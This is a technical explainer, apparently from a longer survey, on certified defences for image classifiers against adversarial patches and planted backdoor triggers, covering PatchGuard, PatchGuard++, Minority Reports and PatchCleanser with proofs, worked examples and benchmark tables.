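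$$(1 + 4t)\ln(1 + 4t) - 4t = \frac{4}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\xi} .$$

At 90% confidence, the correction is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. For one MNIST network at $\epsilon = 6/255$, 1,000 images gave a guarantee of 84.73%. Larger samples can also raise the certified share, because a single pattern has to work on more images.

Certified training can also use the fact that a universal perturbation is shared across images. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* attacks every image in a training batch, then adds each resulting perturbation to the other images and computes the IBP loss on a small box around each sum. It leaves out the perturbation made for the image itself, because a perturbation that fools only one image is not universal. This penalizes the network less than SABR does, and clean accuracy was up to 10.3% higher than with earlier certified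 training. Certified accuracy against shared perturbations was 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for networks trained only on universal attacks.

Whether such a bound detects a planted backdoor depends on how much the trigger changes each pixel. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the MNIST training images with a faint pattern that changed no pixel by more than 5/255. The certified share fell sharply before the radius reached 5/255, but did not for a clean network. When the trigger was a bright square, the poisoned and clean networks gave the same results, because adding the square moves an image outside any small $\ell_\infty$ ball around it.

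### Ruling out a trigger of a given shape

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) study triggers like the bright square. They ask whether any small stamp, placed at the same position on every image, can make the network assign images to a chosen target class. As in the patch defence, each stamp pixel can take any value in $[0, 1]$, but the stamp must be identical in every image.

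Their verifier goes through the positions one at a time, 676 of them for a 3-by-3 stamp on an MNIST image. At each position it runs DeepPoly, one of the linear bound methods, on $K$ images to get constraints that link the nine stamp pixels to the class scores. It then adds the condition that the target class must have the highest score on every image, and uses a solver to check whether any stamp satisfies all the constraints together. If none does at any position, no 3-by-3 trigger can succeed on all $K$ images.

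Proving that no single trigger works on all $K$ images is much easier than proving robustness to patches, because the verifier can rule out a position if even one image resists every stamp there. Pham and Sun tested 51 networks with 100 images and all ten target classes, and verified 455 of the 510 network-target pairs. They verified every target for the six largest networks, only one of which had certified training.

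But real triggers rarely work on every image, so ruling out a perfect trigger is a weak guarantee. Pham and Sun therefore add a statistical test. A trigger that works on a share $\theta$ of images works on all $K$ images in a random batch with probability $\theta^K$, which is 59% for $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$. If such a trigger existed, the verifier could clear at most 41% of random batches. If it clears significantly more, the test rules out any trigger with a success rate of 90% or higher, subject to a small chance of error.

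$K$ is hard to choose because a stamp that fools every image in a very small batch often exists even in a sound network. A large $K$ brings $\theta^K$ close to zero, so the test needs a long run of cleared batches. The best setting was $K = 5$ and $\theta = 0.9$, with which three of six small networks passed for all ten target classes and a fourth passed for nine. Even so, a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons took more than five hours, and several other runs reached their time limits.

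When the verifier cannot rule out a trigger, it tries to construct one. Pham and Sun trained 45 networks on poisoned data, and their method recovered the planted white square in all 33 networks where the backdoor worked. It also found triggers with at least 80% success for two target classes in a network trained on clean data. Finding a trigger therefore does not prove that the network was poisoned, though a user would have reason to distrust it either way.

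The user has to state the trigger's shape in advance. A larger square covers any smaller trigger inside it, but it loosens the bounds and may leave the result undecided. Triggers that depend on the image are harder to handle. Pham and Sun expect their constraints could describe a pattern blended into the picture at a known strength, because blending is linear. For a trigger that imitates a reflection, they would have to model where the reflection falls in each image.

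## How does PatchGuard recover the correct label under a patch?

PatchGuard limits the spread of a patch's influence that costs IBP so much accuracy, and it masks suspicious features instead of bounding every neuron.

### Two weaknesses of ordinary classifiers

Xiang and colleagues began by studying how patches fool ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Its convolutional layers turn an image into a grid of local features. The network averages these features, then applies one linear layer to get the class scores. Both steps are linear, so applying the final layer at each grid position first and averaging afterwards gives the same scores. Each position then has its own score for every class, called its class evidence.

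In tests on ImageNette, ResNet-50 misclassified 99.1% of images attacked with patches covering 3% of the pixels. The patches raised the share of grid positions favouring a wrong class from 15.3% to 56.4%. The other 44% still favoured the correct class, but they were usually not enough to keep the prediction correct.

The patch reached so many positions because each feature of ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels. That is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel photograph, so a patch anywhere in the picture can influence every feature. Many positions still gave the right answer because a feature depends mostly on the centre of its receptive field.

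Xiang and colleagues found that patches create extremely large evidence for the wrong class at some positions. Averaging across positions lets these few values outweigh the evidence for the correct class at the others.

### Networks with small receptive fields

After two layers of 3-by-3 filters, an output depends on a 5-by-5 area of the input. If one layer uses 1-by-1 filters instead, the area is 3 by 3.

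BagNet applies this idea to ResNet-50, replacing many of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced it to make classifiers easier to interpret, by showing exactly how much evidence each small square of the image contributes. BagNet ignores how the squares are arranged, so a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle. Even so, a BagNet with a receptive field of only 17 by 17 pixels had the correct class among its top five predictions for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as often as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

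Another way to get small receptive fields is to cut the image into pieces and run an ordinary classifier on each one. This version of PatchGuard uses derandomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. For CIFAR-10, the pieces are vertical bands four pixels wide, one starting at each of the 32 columns and wrapping around at the edge. PatchGuard treats the classifier's output for each band as one local feature.

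Bands take much more computation than BagNet, because each band needs its own pass through a network. Xiang and colleagues measured 404 milliseconds per ImageNette image for PatchGuard with bands and 17 with BagNet, compared with 12 for an undefended ResNet-50. BagNet's speed relative to ResNet-50 depends on how one measures it, though. When Brendel and Bethge processed images in batches of 64, BagNet handled 155 images per second and ResNet-50 handled 570.

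### How many features can a patch reach?

Take one row of pixels and suppose that the receptive fields are $r$ pixels wide and start at pixels $0, s, 2s$ and so on, where $s$ is the stride. A patch of width $p$ covers pixels $a$ to $a + p - 1$. It overlaps the receptive field that starts at pixel $ks$ exactly when

$$a - r + 1 \;\le\; ks \;\le\; a + p - 1 .$$

This range contains $p + r - 1$ whole numbers, and at most one in every $s$ consecutive numbers is a multiple of $s$. The patch can therefore reach at most

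$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

neighbouring features in each direction.

BagNet-17 has 17-pixel receptive fields and a stride of 8. A 32-by-32 patch, about 2% of a 224-by-224 photograph, gives $w = \lceil 48/8 \rceil = 6$. The network extracts 26 by 26 local features from the photograph, so the patch can corrupt at most 36 of the 676, or about 5%. The CIFAR-10 bands are 4 pixels wide with a stride of 1, so a 5-by-5 patch touches 8 of the 32 bands.

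### Robust masking

The defence doesn't know which features the patch has corrupted, only that they all lie within some $w$-by-$w$ window of the grid. It processes each class separately:

1. Set all negative evidence for the class to zero.
2. Add up the evidence inside every possible window and find the window with the most.
3. If that window holds more than a share $T$ of the class's total evidence, mask it by setting its evidence to zero.
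4. Add up what remains. This is the class's score.

The model predicts the class with the highest score. Setting negative evidence to zero stops an attacker from drastically lowering the true class's score by putting $-1000$ at one position. This clipping lowers the accuracy of an otherwise undefended BagNet-17 on ImageNette only from 95.9% to 95.5%.

Xiang and colleagues use $T = 0$ by default, so the defence masks a window for every class with any evidence, even in unaltered images. The score of class $c$ is then

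$$s_c = \sum_i u_c(i) \;-\; \max_W \sum_{i \in W} u_c(i),$$

where $u_c(i)$ is the clipped evidence for the class at position $i$ and $W$ ranges over all windows. Masking unaltered images does little harm because the evidence usually comes from many parts of the picture. When they covered every possible 6-by-6 window of BagNet-17's features in turn, average accuracy on ImageNette fell by only 0.1 points.

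### Why the attacker cannot get past the mask

Suppose the patch controls the features in a window $M$. Let $t$ be the evidence for a wrong class outside $M$, which the attacker cannot change, and $e$ the evidence for that class inside $M$, which the attacker can set to any non-negative value. If the defence masks a window holding evidence $e'$, the class ends with a score of $t + e - e'$. There are four cases:

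- The mask covers $M$ exactly. Then $e' = e$ and the score is $t$.
- The mask covers a window that doesn't touch $M$. The defence picks the window with the most evidence, so $e' \ge e$ and the score is at most $t$.
- The mask covers part of $M$. Again $e' \ge e$. Some of the attacker's evidence survives, but the mask removes at least as much genuine evidence for the same class.
- The defence masks nothing. Then $M$ holds at most a share $T$ of the total, so $e \le tT/(1-T)$ and the score is at most $t/(1-T)$.

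The score of a wrong class therefore never exceeds $t/(1-T)$, or $t$ when $T = 0$. If the attacker adds a lot of evidence, the mask removes it or other evidence at least as large, and adding only a little doesn't help the attacker.

The attacker can also lower the score of the true class. At $T = 0$, the best they can do is to set its evidence to zero everywhere in $M$. Any evidence they left there would raise the total by its full amount and the largest window sum by no more than that, so the score could not fall. The defence then makes things worse by masking the best remaining window. The true class $y$ keeps at least

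$$\underline{s}_y(M) = \sum_{i \notin M} u_y(i) \;-\; \max_W \sum_{i \in W,\, i \notin M} u_y(i) .$$

The image gets a certificate if, for every window $M$, this is greater than the evidence outside $M$ for every wrong class.

The argument for the true class fails if $T$ is positive, because extra evidence in $M$ can then make the defence mask a window it would otherwise have kept. Take $T = 0.5$, windows of two features and true-class evidence of $(2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 2)$, where the attacker has set the middle two features to zero. The highest-scoring window holds exactly half the total, so the defence masks nothing and the score is 8. If the attacker sets the third feature to 10, the defence masks the second and third features, and the score falls to 6. The published certification procedure uses 8 as its lower bound, which is too high. The paper's main results are unaffected because they use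 $T = 0$.

That setting also works best in practice. At $T = 1$, which turns masking off, clean accuracy on ImageNette rises from 95.0% to 95.5%, but certified accuracy against a 2% patch falls from 86.7% to zero.

### A worked certificate

In a small example, six features lie in a row and a patch can reach two neighbouring ones. The evidence is $(4, 4, 3, 3, 4, 4)$ for the true class and $(1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1)$ for a wrong class, and $T = 0$. Without an attack, the totals are 22 and 4 before masking and 14 and 2 after it.

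Suppose the attacker controls the first two features, sets the true class's evidence there to zero and gives the wrong class 50 at each. Ordinary summing would give 14 for the true class and 103 for the wrong one, so the attack would succeed. Robust masking removes both 50s and leaves the wrong class with 3. For the true class, it masks the last two features and leaves 6. The attacker could try to avoid the mask with smaller values, such as 1 at each position. The wrong class's total would then be 5, and masking its highest-scoring window would remove 2, again leaving 3.

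The certification test repeats this calculation for all five windows.

| Features the attacker controls | Most the wrong class can reach | Least the true class can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 14 − 8 = 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 15 − 8 = 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 16 − 8 = 8 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 15 − 8 = 7 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | 14 − 8 = 6 |

The true class stays ahead in every row, so no patch can change the prediction and the image gets a certificate.

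The test needs only one pass through the network, on the unaltered image, however many patch positions there are. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, it then checks 441 windows using only sums. Unlike the IBP defence, PatchGuard doesn't need separate bounds for each position, because it assumes the attacker can set the corrupted features to any value. This assumption is pessimistic, since there may be no real patch that produces the worst values.

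### Other ways to combine the evidence

Robust masking is one of several ways to stop a few corrupted features from deciding the result, and derandomized smoothing uses voting instead. Each band votes for every class whose score passes a threshold, and the class with the most votes wins. With bands of width $s$ and a patch of width $m$, the attacker can change at most $m + s - 1$ votes for each class. The attacker can remove that many votes from the leader and add as many to a rival, so a lead of more than $2(m + s - 1)$ votes is safe. For the CIFAR-10 bands, the lead must be more than 16 votes.

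Random Ablation has too many pixel selections to try them all. Using whole bands leaves only 32 selections on CIFAR-10, so Levine and Feizi can count every vote, which makes the guarantee certain. In their tests, counting every vote certified 57.4% of the CIFAR-10 validation images, while randomly sampling bands certified 50.4%.

Clipped BagNet, also from 2020, uses BagNet but passes the evidence $u$ at each position through $\tanh(0.05u - 1)$, which limits it to between $-1$ and 1. If a patch can corrupt $k$ positions, the true class still wins when its total over the unaffected positions exceeds every other class's by more than $2k$. The corrupted values stay in the sum, so the attacker has more influence than under robust masking.

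*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) introduces BagCert, which also uses a network with small receptive fields. The network gives each class a score of 0 or 1 at each position. BagCert certifies an image if, for every possible patch location, the true class's lead at the positions the patch can't reach exceeds the number of positions it can reach.

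An example from Xiang and colleagues shows why location matters. Eleven neighbouring features vote as follows, with C for correct and W for wrong:

$$\text{C C W C C W C C W C C}$$

A patch can corrupt any three votes in a row. The correct class leads 8 to 3, but derandomized smoothing cannot certify the image because it needs a lead of at least 6. Any three votes in a row already include one wrong vote, so the attacker can flip only two correct ones, and the correct class still wins 6 to 5. BagCert certifies the image because the correct class leads by 4 among the other eight votes, which is more than the three votes the patch can corrupt. Robust masking also certifies it, since masking leaves the wrong class with at most 2 votes and the correct class with at least 4.

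Metzen and Yatsura applied both tests to the same trained networks. Using the patch's location raised certified accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet. They also suggest that interval bounds could tighten the test further by replacing the assumption that the attacker fully controls the corrupted scores.

### Results from 2020 and 2021

The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy against square patches covering 2% of the pixels on ImageNette and ImageNet and 2.4% on CIFAR-10. The BagCert figures come from Metzen and Yatsura and the rest from Xiang and colleagues.

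| Defence | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 95.0 / 86.7% | 54.6 / 26.0% | 83.9 / 47.3% |
| PatchGuard with bands | 92.1 / 79.9% | 43.6 / 15.7% | 84.6 / 57.7% |
| Clipped BagNet | 94.9 / 60.9% | 49.5 / 7.1% | 84.2 / 9.3% |
| Derandomized smoothing with bands | 92.1 / 79.1% | 44.4 / 14.0% | 83.9 / 56.2% |
| BagCert | | 22.9% certified | 86 / 60% |

All of these defences have far higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the IBP patch defence, which reaches 47.8%, and all except Clipped BagNet also certify many more images.

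Masking at test time accounts for only part of PatchGuard's large lead over Clipped BagNet. Xiang and colleagues also trained their BagNets with a mask over the region that held the most evidence for the true class, so that the networks learned to spread their evidence. Without this training, PatchGuard's certified accuracy was 13.3% on ImageNet and 31.7% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the training added about 13 points, and PatchGuard's lead without it was about 6 points.

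For bands, the advantage of masking is small. On CIFAR-10, PatchGuard is 1.5 points ahead of derandomized smoothing in the table, but Levine and Feizi themselves reported 57.6% for smoothing on 5,000 test images, almost the same as PatchGuard's 57.7%.

The results for vertical bands also depend heavily on the patch being square. A patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high has about the same area as a 5-by-5 square but touches 27 of the 32 bands. Metzen and Yatsura found that such patches reduce the certified accuracy of derandomized smoothing with bands to almost zero, while BagCert certified at least 40% of the images for every rectangle of 24 pixels. They argue that an attacker has no reason to prefer a square. PatchGuard with BagNet handles elongated patches much better than the bands do. Its certified accuracy on ImageNette stayed between 78.0% and 80.7% against patches of 2,100 to 2,300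 pixels, with shapes from 16 by 144 to 144 by 16.

BagCert has the best CIFAR-10 result in the table. Metzen and Yatsura claimed that BagCert also had higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than every earlier defence, but they compared it with the first version of PatchGuard, from May 2020. PatchGuard's later figure of 26.0% is higher than BagCert's 22.9%.

### The cost of small receptive fields

An undefended ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 56.5% for an undefended BagNet-17 and 54.6% for PatchGuard with BagNet. Switching to a network with small receptive fields therefore accounts for about 20 points of the 21.5-point drop from ResNet-50 to PatchGuard, before any masking.

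The mistakes Brendel and Bethge describe suggest why. BagNet confuses typewriters with handheld computers, because their keys look alike through a small square, and flamingos with storks. It often recognises a tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it. Such clues are enough for ImageNette, whose ten classes include the tench but few lookalikes, and BagNet-17 is less than 4 points behind ResNet-50 there. Among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many more share the same local details.

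Similar classes also make certification harder on ImageNet, because the true class must outscore all 999 others. PatchGuard certifies fewer than half of the images it classifies correctly. If the true class only has to be in the top two, the share of test images certified rises from 26.0% to 43.8%. So for nearly 18% of test images, only one wrong class prevents certification.

Larger receptive fields improve clean accuracy but let the patch reach more features. On ImageNette with a 2% patch, BagNet-33, with a window of 8 by 8 features, reaches 96.3% clean and 86.0% certified accuracy, compared with 91.8% and 82.8% for BagNet-9, whose window is 5 by 5. BagNet-17 is between them in clean accuracy but has the highest certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the smallest receptive field gives the highest certified accuracy, 51.7% for BagNet-9 compared with 42.7% for BagNet-33.

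The defender must also choose the window size before knowing the patch size. Choosing a window that is too large only slightly reduces the share of images certified. On ImageNette, a mask designed for 4.5% patches still certified 86.0% of the images against 1% patches, compared with 89.0% for a mask of the right size. Larger patches are a more basic problem. Against a 96-by-96-pixel patch, which can hide the whole object, PatchGuard certified 50.7% of the ImageNette images. A 192-by-192-pixel patch can affect all 26 features in each direction, leaving no unaffected features to use for classification.

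*PatchCURE* (2023) reports that efficient defences such as PatchGuard are more than 30 percentage points behind the best methods of the time, which need far more computation. As a compromise, it runs layers with small receptive fields once on the image, then applies layers with large receptive fields to the resulting features. Moving more of the network into the second part usually raises clean and certified accuracy but slows the defence.

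## How does PatchGuard++ guarantee a correct label or an alert?

Under PatchGuard, the true class can lose two windows of features, one to the attacker and one to the mask. PatchGuard++ aims only for certified detection, which requires the model to still predict the true class after losing one window. It masks every window of the feature map, one at a time, and makes a prediction with each mask. On an unaltered image, these predictions usually agree with the one made without a mask. Under attack, one of the masks hides every feature the patch has affected, and the prediction made with that mask can reveal that the label is wrong.

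### The defence and the certification test

The defence relies on the network's confidence in each masked prediction, which is the probability of the predicted class. BagNet computes the class probabilities by converting the averaged class evidence into values that add up to 1, as Brendel and Bethge describe.

Xiang and Mittal set a confidence threshold $\tau$ in advance. For each input, the defence works as follows:

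1. Run the network once, keep the feature map and record the ordinary prediction.
2. Set all features inside one window to zero and make a new prediction from the rest.
3. If the new prediction has a different label and its confidence is above $\tau$, raise an alert and stop.
4. Otherwise, move to the next window. If no window raises an alert, return the ordinary prediction.

PatchGuard++ ignores any masked prediction with confidence below $\tau$. This avoids some needless alerts, because the network may predict another class with low confidence when a mask hides part of an object.

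The certification test runs on an unaltered image whose true label $y$ is known. Write $u$ for its feature map and $u_{-W}$ for the same map with window $W$ set to zero. The image gets a certificate if

$$\text{for every window } W: \qquad \text{label}(u_{-W}) = y \quad \text{and} \quad \text{confidence}(u_{-W}) > \tau .$$

The published pseudocode has a small gap because its test accepts a confidence exactly equal to $\tau$, but its defence ignores a prediction with that confidence. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) closes the gap by restating the test with a strict inequality.

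### Why a wrong label always raises an alert

Suppose an attacker puts a patch on a certified image, which changes the feature map from $u$ to $u'$. The receptive fields are small, so all the changed features lie inside some window $W^*$, and the defence tries that window along with all the others. Once it sets the features in $W^*$ to zero, nothing of the attack is left:

$$u'_{-W^*} = u_{-W^*} .$$

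The certificate guarantees that the prediction from $u_{-W^*}$ is $y$, with confidence above $\tau$. The defence therefore gets the same prediction, with the same confidence, from the attacked image. If the ordinary prediction is wrong, it disagrees with this one and the defence raises an alert. If the ordinary prediction is $y$, the defence returns $y$ unless another masked prediction disagrees, in which case it raises an alert.

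PatchGuard++'s proof only requires that one of the masks hide all the corrupted features. Unlike PatchGuard's proof, it doesn't limit how much evidence the attacker can add. It also needs no clipping and doesn't depend on how the network combines its features.

### The six-feature example again

In the example from the previous section, a patch can reach two neighbouring features, and the evidence is $(4, 4, 3, 3, 4, 4)$ for the true class and $(1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1)$ for the wrong class. The table shows the evidence that remains after each mask is applied. The confidence is computed from averages over all six positions, with the masked ones counted as zero.

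| Masked features | True class total | Wrong class total | Confidence in the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 3 | 86% |
| 2 and 3 | 15 | 3 | 88% |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 2 | 91% |
| 4 and 5 | 15 | 3 | 88% |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 3 | 86% |

At $\tau = 0.8$, the image gets a certificate. The attack from the previous section leaves the first two features at 0 for the true class and 50 each for the wrong one, so the ordinary prediction is wrong. Masking those two features still gives the true class with 86% confidence, so the defence raises an alert.

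At $\tau = 0.9$, the same attack succeeds. The defence ignores the 86% prediction, and the other four masks leave at least one of the 50s in place, so their predictions agree with the wrong label. The defence returns that label without an alert.

The defence doesn't simply return the label of the masked prediction that disagrees, because that label can be wrong. In the first attack it would be correct. But suppose the attacker gives the wrong class only 5 at each position. The totals are then 14 to 13, and the ordinary prediction is still correct. Masking the last two features leaves 6 to 12, so this masked prediction picks the wrong class, with 73% confidence. At $\tau = 0.7$ the defence raises an alert.

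The example also shows why detection is easier to certify than recovery. If the wrong class had evidence of 2 at every position, PatchGuard could not certify the image, because an attacker who controlled the first two features would leave the wrong class with 8, and the true class would keep only 6 after the second loss. PatchGuard++ compares 14 with 8 for the same window and certifies the image at $\tau = 0.7$.

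### How many masks?

Xiang and Mittal use BagNet-33, which needs an 8-by-8 window for a 32-pixel patch at a stride of 8. Without padding, a 224-pixel photograph has room for 24 of its receptive fields in each direction:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{224 - 33}{8} \right\rfloor + 1 = 24 .$$

The same calculation gives the map width of 26 that Xiang and colleagues report for BagNet-17. An 8-by-8 window has 17 positions in each direction on a 24-by-24 map, so the defence makes 289 masked predictions. Each mask hides 64 of the 576 features, or about 11%.

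These predictions require little computation because the defence extracts the features only once. For each mask, it subtracts the evidence inside the window from the class totals and recomputes the probabilities.

### Results and the choice of threshold

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The patches are square and cover 2% of the pixels on ImageNette and ImageNet, and 2.4% on CIFAR-10. A false alert on an unaltered image counts as an error in clean accuracy.

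| Threshold | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 0.8$ | 96.9 / 87.7% | 62.9 / 28.0% | 84.8 / 68.9% |
| $\tau = 0.7$ | 96.6 / 90.2% | 62.7 / 32.0% | 82.5 / 71.7% |
| $\tau = 0.6$ | 96.1 / 91.8% | 62.1 / 35.5% | 80.2 / 74.3% |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | 95.3 / 92.9% | 60.9 / 39.0% | 78.0 / 76.3% |

The paper reports certified accuracy for ImageNette at $\tau = 0.5$ as 92.2% in its text and 92.9% in its table. The difference is too small to affect any comparison here.

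Lowering $\tau$ makes more masked predictions count, so more images pass the certification test, but more unaltered images raise alerts. Xiang and Mittal observe that certified accuracy rises much faster than clean accuracy falls. This holds on ImageNet, where lowering $\tau$ from 0.8 to 0.5 raises certified accuracy by 11 points and reduces clean accuracy by 2. On CIFAR-10, the same change raises certified accuracy by 7.4 points and reduces clean accuracy by 6.8, and in the last step, from 0.6 to 0.5, clean accuracy falls slightly more than certified accuracy rises. Even on ImageNet, each point of certified accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy at lower thresholds. At $\tau = 0.3$, the defence reaches 56.1% clean and 45.4% certified accuracy.

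On ImageNette, PatchGuard with BagNet-33 certifies recovery for 86.0% of the images. At $\tau = 0.6$, PatchGuard++ has almost the same clean accuracy and certifies detection for 91.8%. Xiang and colleagues' earlier masking test on BagNet-17 had suggested a similar difference. In that test, at least one of the 6-by-6 masks led to a wrong prediction on 7.3% of ImageNette images, so the other 92.7% would pass the detection test at $\tau = 0$.

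### Minority Reports

The idea of checking masked predictions for disagreement comes from an earlier defence that masks pixels instead of features. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) slides a grey 7-by-7 square over a CIFAR-10 image one pixel at a time and classifies each of the 676 partly covered images. The square is two pixels wider than the 5-by-5 patch it has to hide, so there is always a 3-by-3 block of neighbouring placements that each cover the patch completely. The attacker cannot influence the predictions for these nine placements.

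Each such block of nine predictions votes for a class if its average confidence in that class, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains. If all the votes go to one class, the defence returns that class, and if two classes receive votes, it raises an alert. The defence certifies an image when every block votes for the true class, because any patch will leave at least one of those votes unchanged. Its name refers to these unchanged votes, which may be a small minority in an attacked image.

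Averaging over nine placements prevents a single odd prediction from triggering an alert. The classifier still has to work on partly covered images, so McCoyd and colleagues trained it on images with a randomly placed square hidden. They found the defence extremely ineffective without this training.

They report three settings on CIFAR-10, with clean/certified accuracy of 92.4%/43.8%, 90.6%/62.1%, and 78.8%/77.6%. The last setting is slightly better than PatchGuard++ at $\tau = 0.5$ on both measures. Minority Reports can also reach higher clean accuracy because it doesn't need a network with small receptive fields. But it reruns the whole classifier for every mask, and Xiang and Mittal say it takes 100 times as much computation as PatchGuard++.

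*PatchGuard++* also lists Minority Reports as computationally infeasible on ImageNet. With one-pixel steps, a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel photograph would require more than 36,000 classifier runs. McCoyd and colleagues had suggested larger steps for such images, with a larger mask to compensate. By their formula, 8-pixel steps need a 56-pixel mask, which reduces the number of runs to 484. *PatchCleanser* later reports certified accuracy of up to 74.3% for Minority Reports on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image.

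### What alerts cost in practice

Any patch that would make the undefended network misclassify a certified image always triggers an alert, so an attacker can force alerts on many images. *PatchCleanser* notes the same weakness in Minority Reports, which an attacker can always force to abstain. A sticker on a road sign could therefore make every passing self-driving car with such a defence hand control to its driver.

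Alerts also occur without any attack. Zhou and colleagues measured how often by applying the PatchGuard++ rule to MAE, a network that classifies 82.5% of ImageNet images correctly. MAE has no small receptive fields, so they masked pixels, using 36 masks per image. The table gives their results for a 32-pixel patch, and the rates in its last three columns are for unaltered images.

| Threshold | Certified accuracy | Correctly classified images that raise an alert | Misclassified images that raise no alert | Accuracy when there is no alert |
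|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 0$ | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% | 91.3% |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | 61.4% | 5.6% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| $\tau = 0.8$ | 42.4% | 0.7% | 98.3% | 82.7% |
| $\tau = 0.9$ | 13.7% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 82.6% |

At $\tau = 0.5$, 10,000 unaltered images would produce about 460 alerts on correctly classified images and about 340 on misclassified ones. If real patches are rare, nearly all alerts will be on images without a patch. A threshold of 0.9 removes almost all of these alerts but also removes most of the certificates.

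The same experiment suggests how much the small receptive fields reduce accuracy. If alerts count as errors, MAE at $\tau = 0.5$ has 77.9% clean accuracy and 61.4% certified accuracy, compared with 60.9% and 39.0% for BagNet-33. Most later detection methods also mask pixels and use stronger networks.

The absence of an alert is weak evidence that a label is correct. At $\tau = 0.5$, labels returned without an alert are right 84.7% of the time, only about two percentage points above the network's ordinary accuracy. The defence checks whether predictions disagree, so it can miss errors that the network makes consistently on an unaltered image. Under attack, the guarantee applies only to images that would have passed the certification test before the patch was added. A user who sees only the patched image cannot check whether the original would have passed.

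When the $\tau = 0$ version failed to certify an image, an attack usually existed. Zhou and colleagues attacked this version with 32-pixel patches and, on ImageNet, could make it mislabel almost all of the uncertified images without raising an alert.

Detection rates are also hard to compare because researchers define the guarantee differently. *CrossCert* requires an alert whenever a patch changes the prediction the model made on the unaltered image. If that prediction was already wrong, it can stand without an alert and the guarantee still holds. PatchGuard++ tests against the true label, so its certificate rules out every wrong label. This stricter test certifies hardly any misclassified images. Among 8,751 ImageNet images that the network misclassified, Zhou and colleagues found only one for which every masked prediction was correct.

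## Can patches be certified without a special network architecture?

PatchGuard and PatchGuard++ mask features, so they need a network with small receptive fields, which lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 points. Masking the image itself works with any image classifier, because hidden pixels cannot influence any feature, however large the receptive fields are. Minority Reports had already masked pixels, but only to detect attacks. *PatchCleanser* uses pixel masks for certified recovery, so it outputs a label instead of raising an alert.

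### Covering every position with few masks

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so at least one mask must hide it completely wherever the attacker puts it. Sliding a mask one pixel at a time would take too many predictions, as with Minority Reports, so PatchCleanser uses larger masks that move in larger steps. In one dimension, masks that are $m$ pixels wide and start every $s$ pixels can hide any patch up to $m - s + 1$ pixels wide. If a patch of that width extends past the right edge of a mask, it must start at least $s$ pixels after that mask's left edge, where the next mask begins.

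The defender can therefore choose the number of masks first. For an image of width $n$, a patch of width $p$ and $g$ masks in each direction, the step and the mask width are

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{g} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1 .$$

A 2% patch is 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel photograph. For this patch, the default of $g = 6$ gives a step of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide. Each of the 36 masks hides about 8% of the image.

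### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser then works as follows:

1. Classify the image once under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, keep that mask in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second one.
3. If all the two-mask predictions agree with the first mask's label, return that label.
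4. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes the network label a dog photograph "cat". Most masks leave the patch visible and still give "cat", but one hides it and gives "dog", and another happens to give "fox". PatchCleanser tests the "dog" and "fox" masks by adding second masks to each. The "dog" mask already hides the patch, so the second masks only hide more of a clean photograph and the label stays "dog". When the "fox" mask is tested, one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the label to "dog". PatchCleanser returns "dog" because the second masks never changed that label.

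An image gets a certificate if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks, a condition called two-mask correctness:

$$f(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M} .$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of masks, $f$ returns the predicted label, and each mask is zero where it hides the image. The two masks can be the same, so the condition also covers each mask applied alone.

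The defence could return a wrong label at three points, and two-mask correctness rules out each of them:

- In step 1, all the labels would have to be wrong. But one mask hides the patch, and the network labels that masked image correctly.
- In step 3, all the two-mask predictions for some first mask would have to be wrong. But one of the second masks hides the patch, and that prediction is correct.
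- In step 4, the most common label would have to be wrong. The mask that hides the patch would then have gone through the second round, where all its predictions are correct, so the defence would already have returned the true label.

The 36 masks form 1,296 ordered pairs, but the order doesn't change the masked picture, so a certificate requires 666 different predictions, 630 with two masks and 36 with one. Running the defence usually requires far fewer. If the first-round predictions all agree, it stops after 36. Each mask whose prediction disagrees adds another 36, up to a worst case of 1,296.

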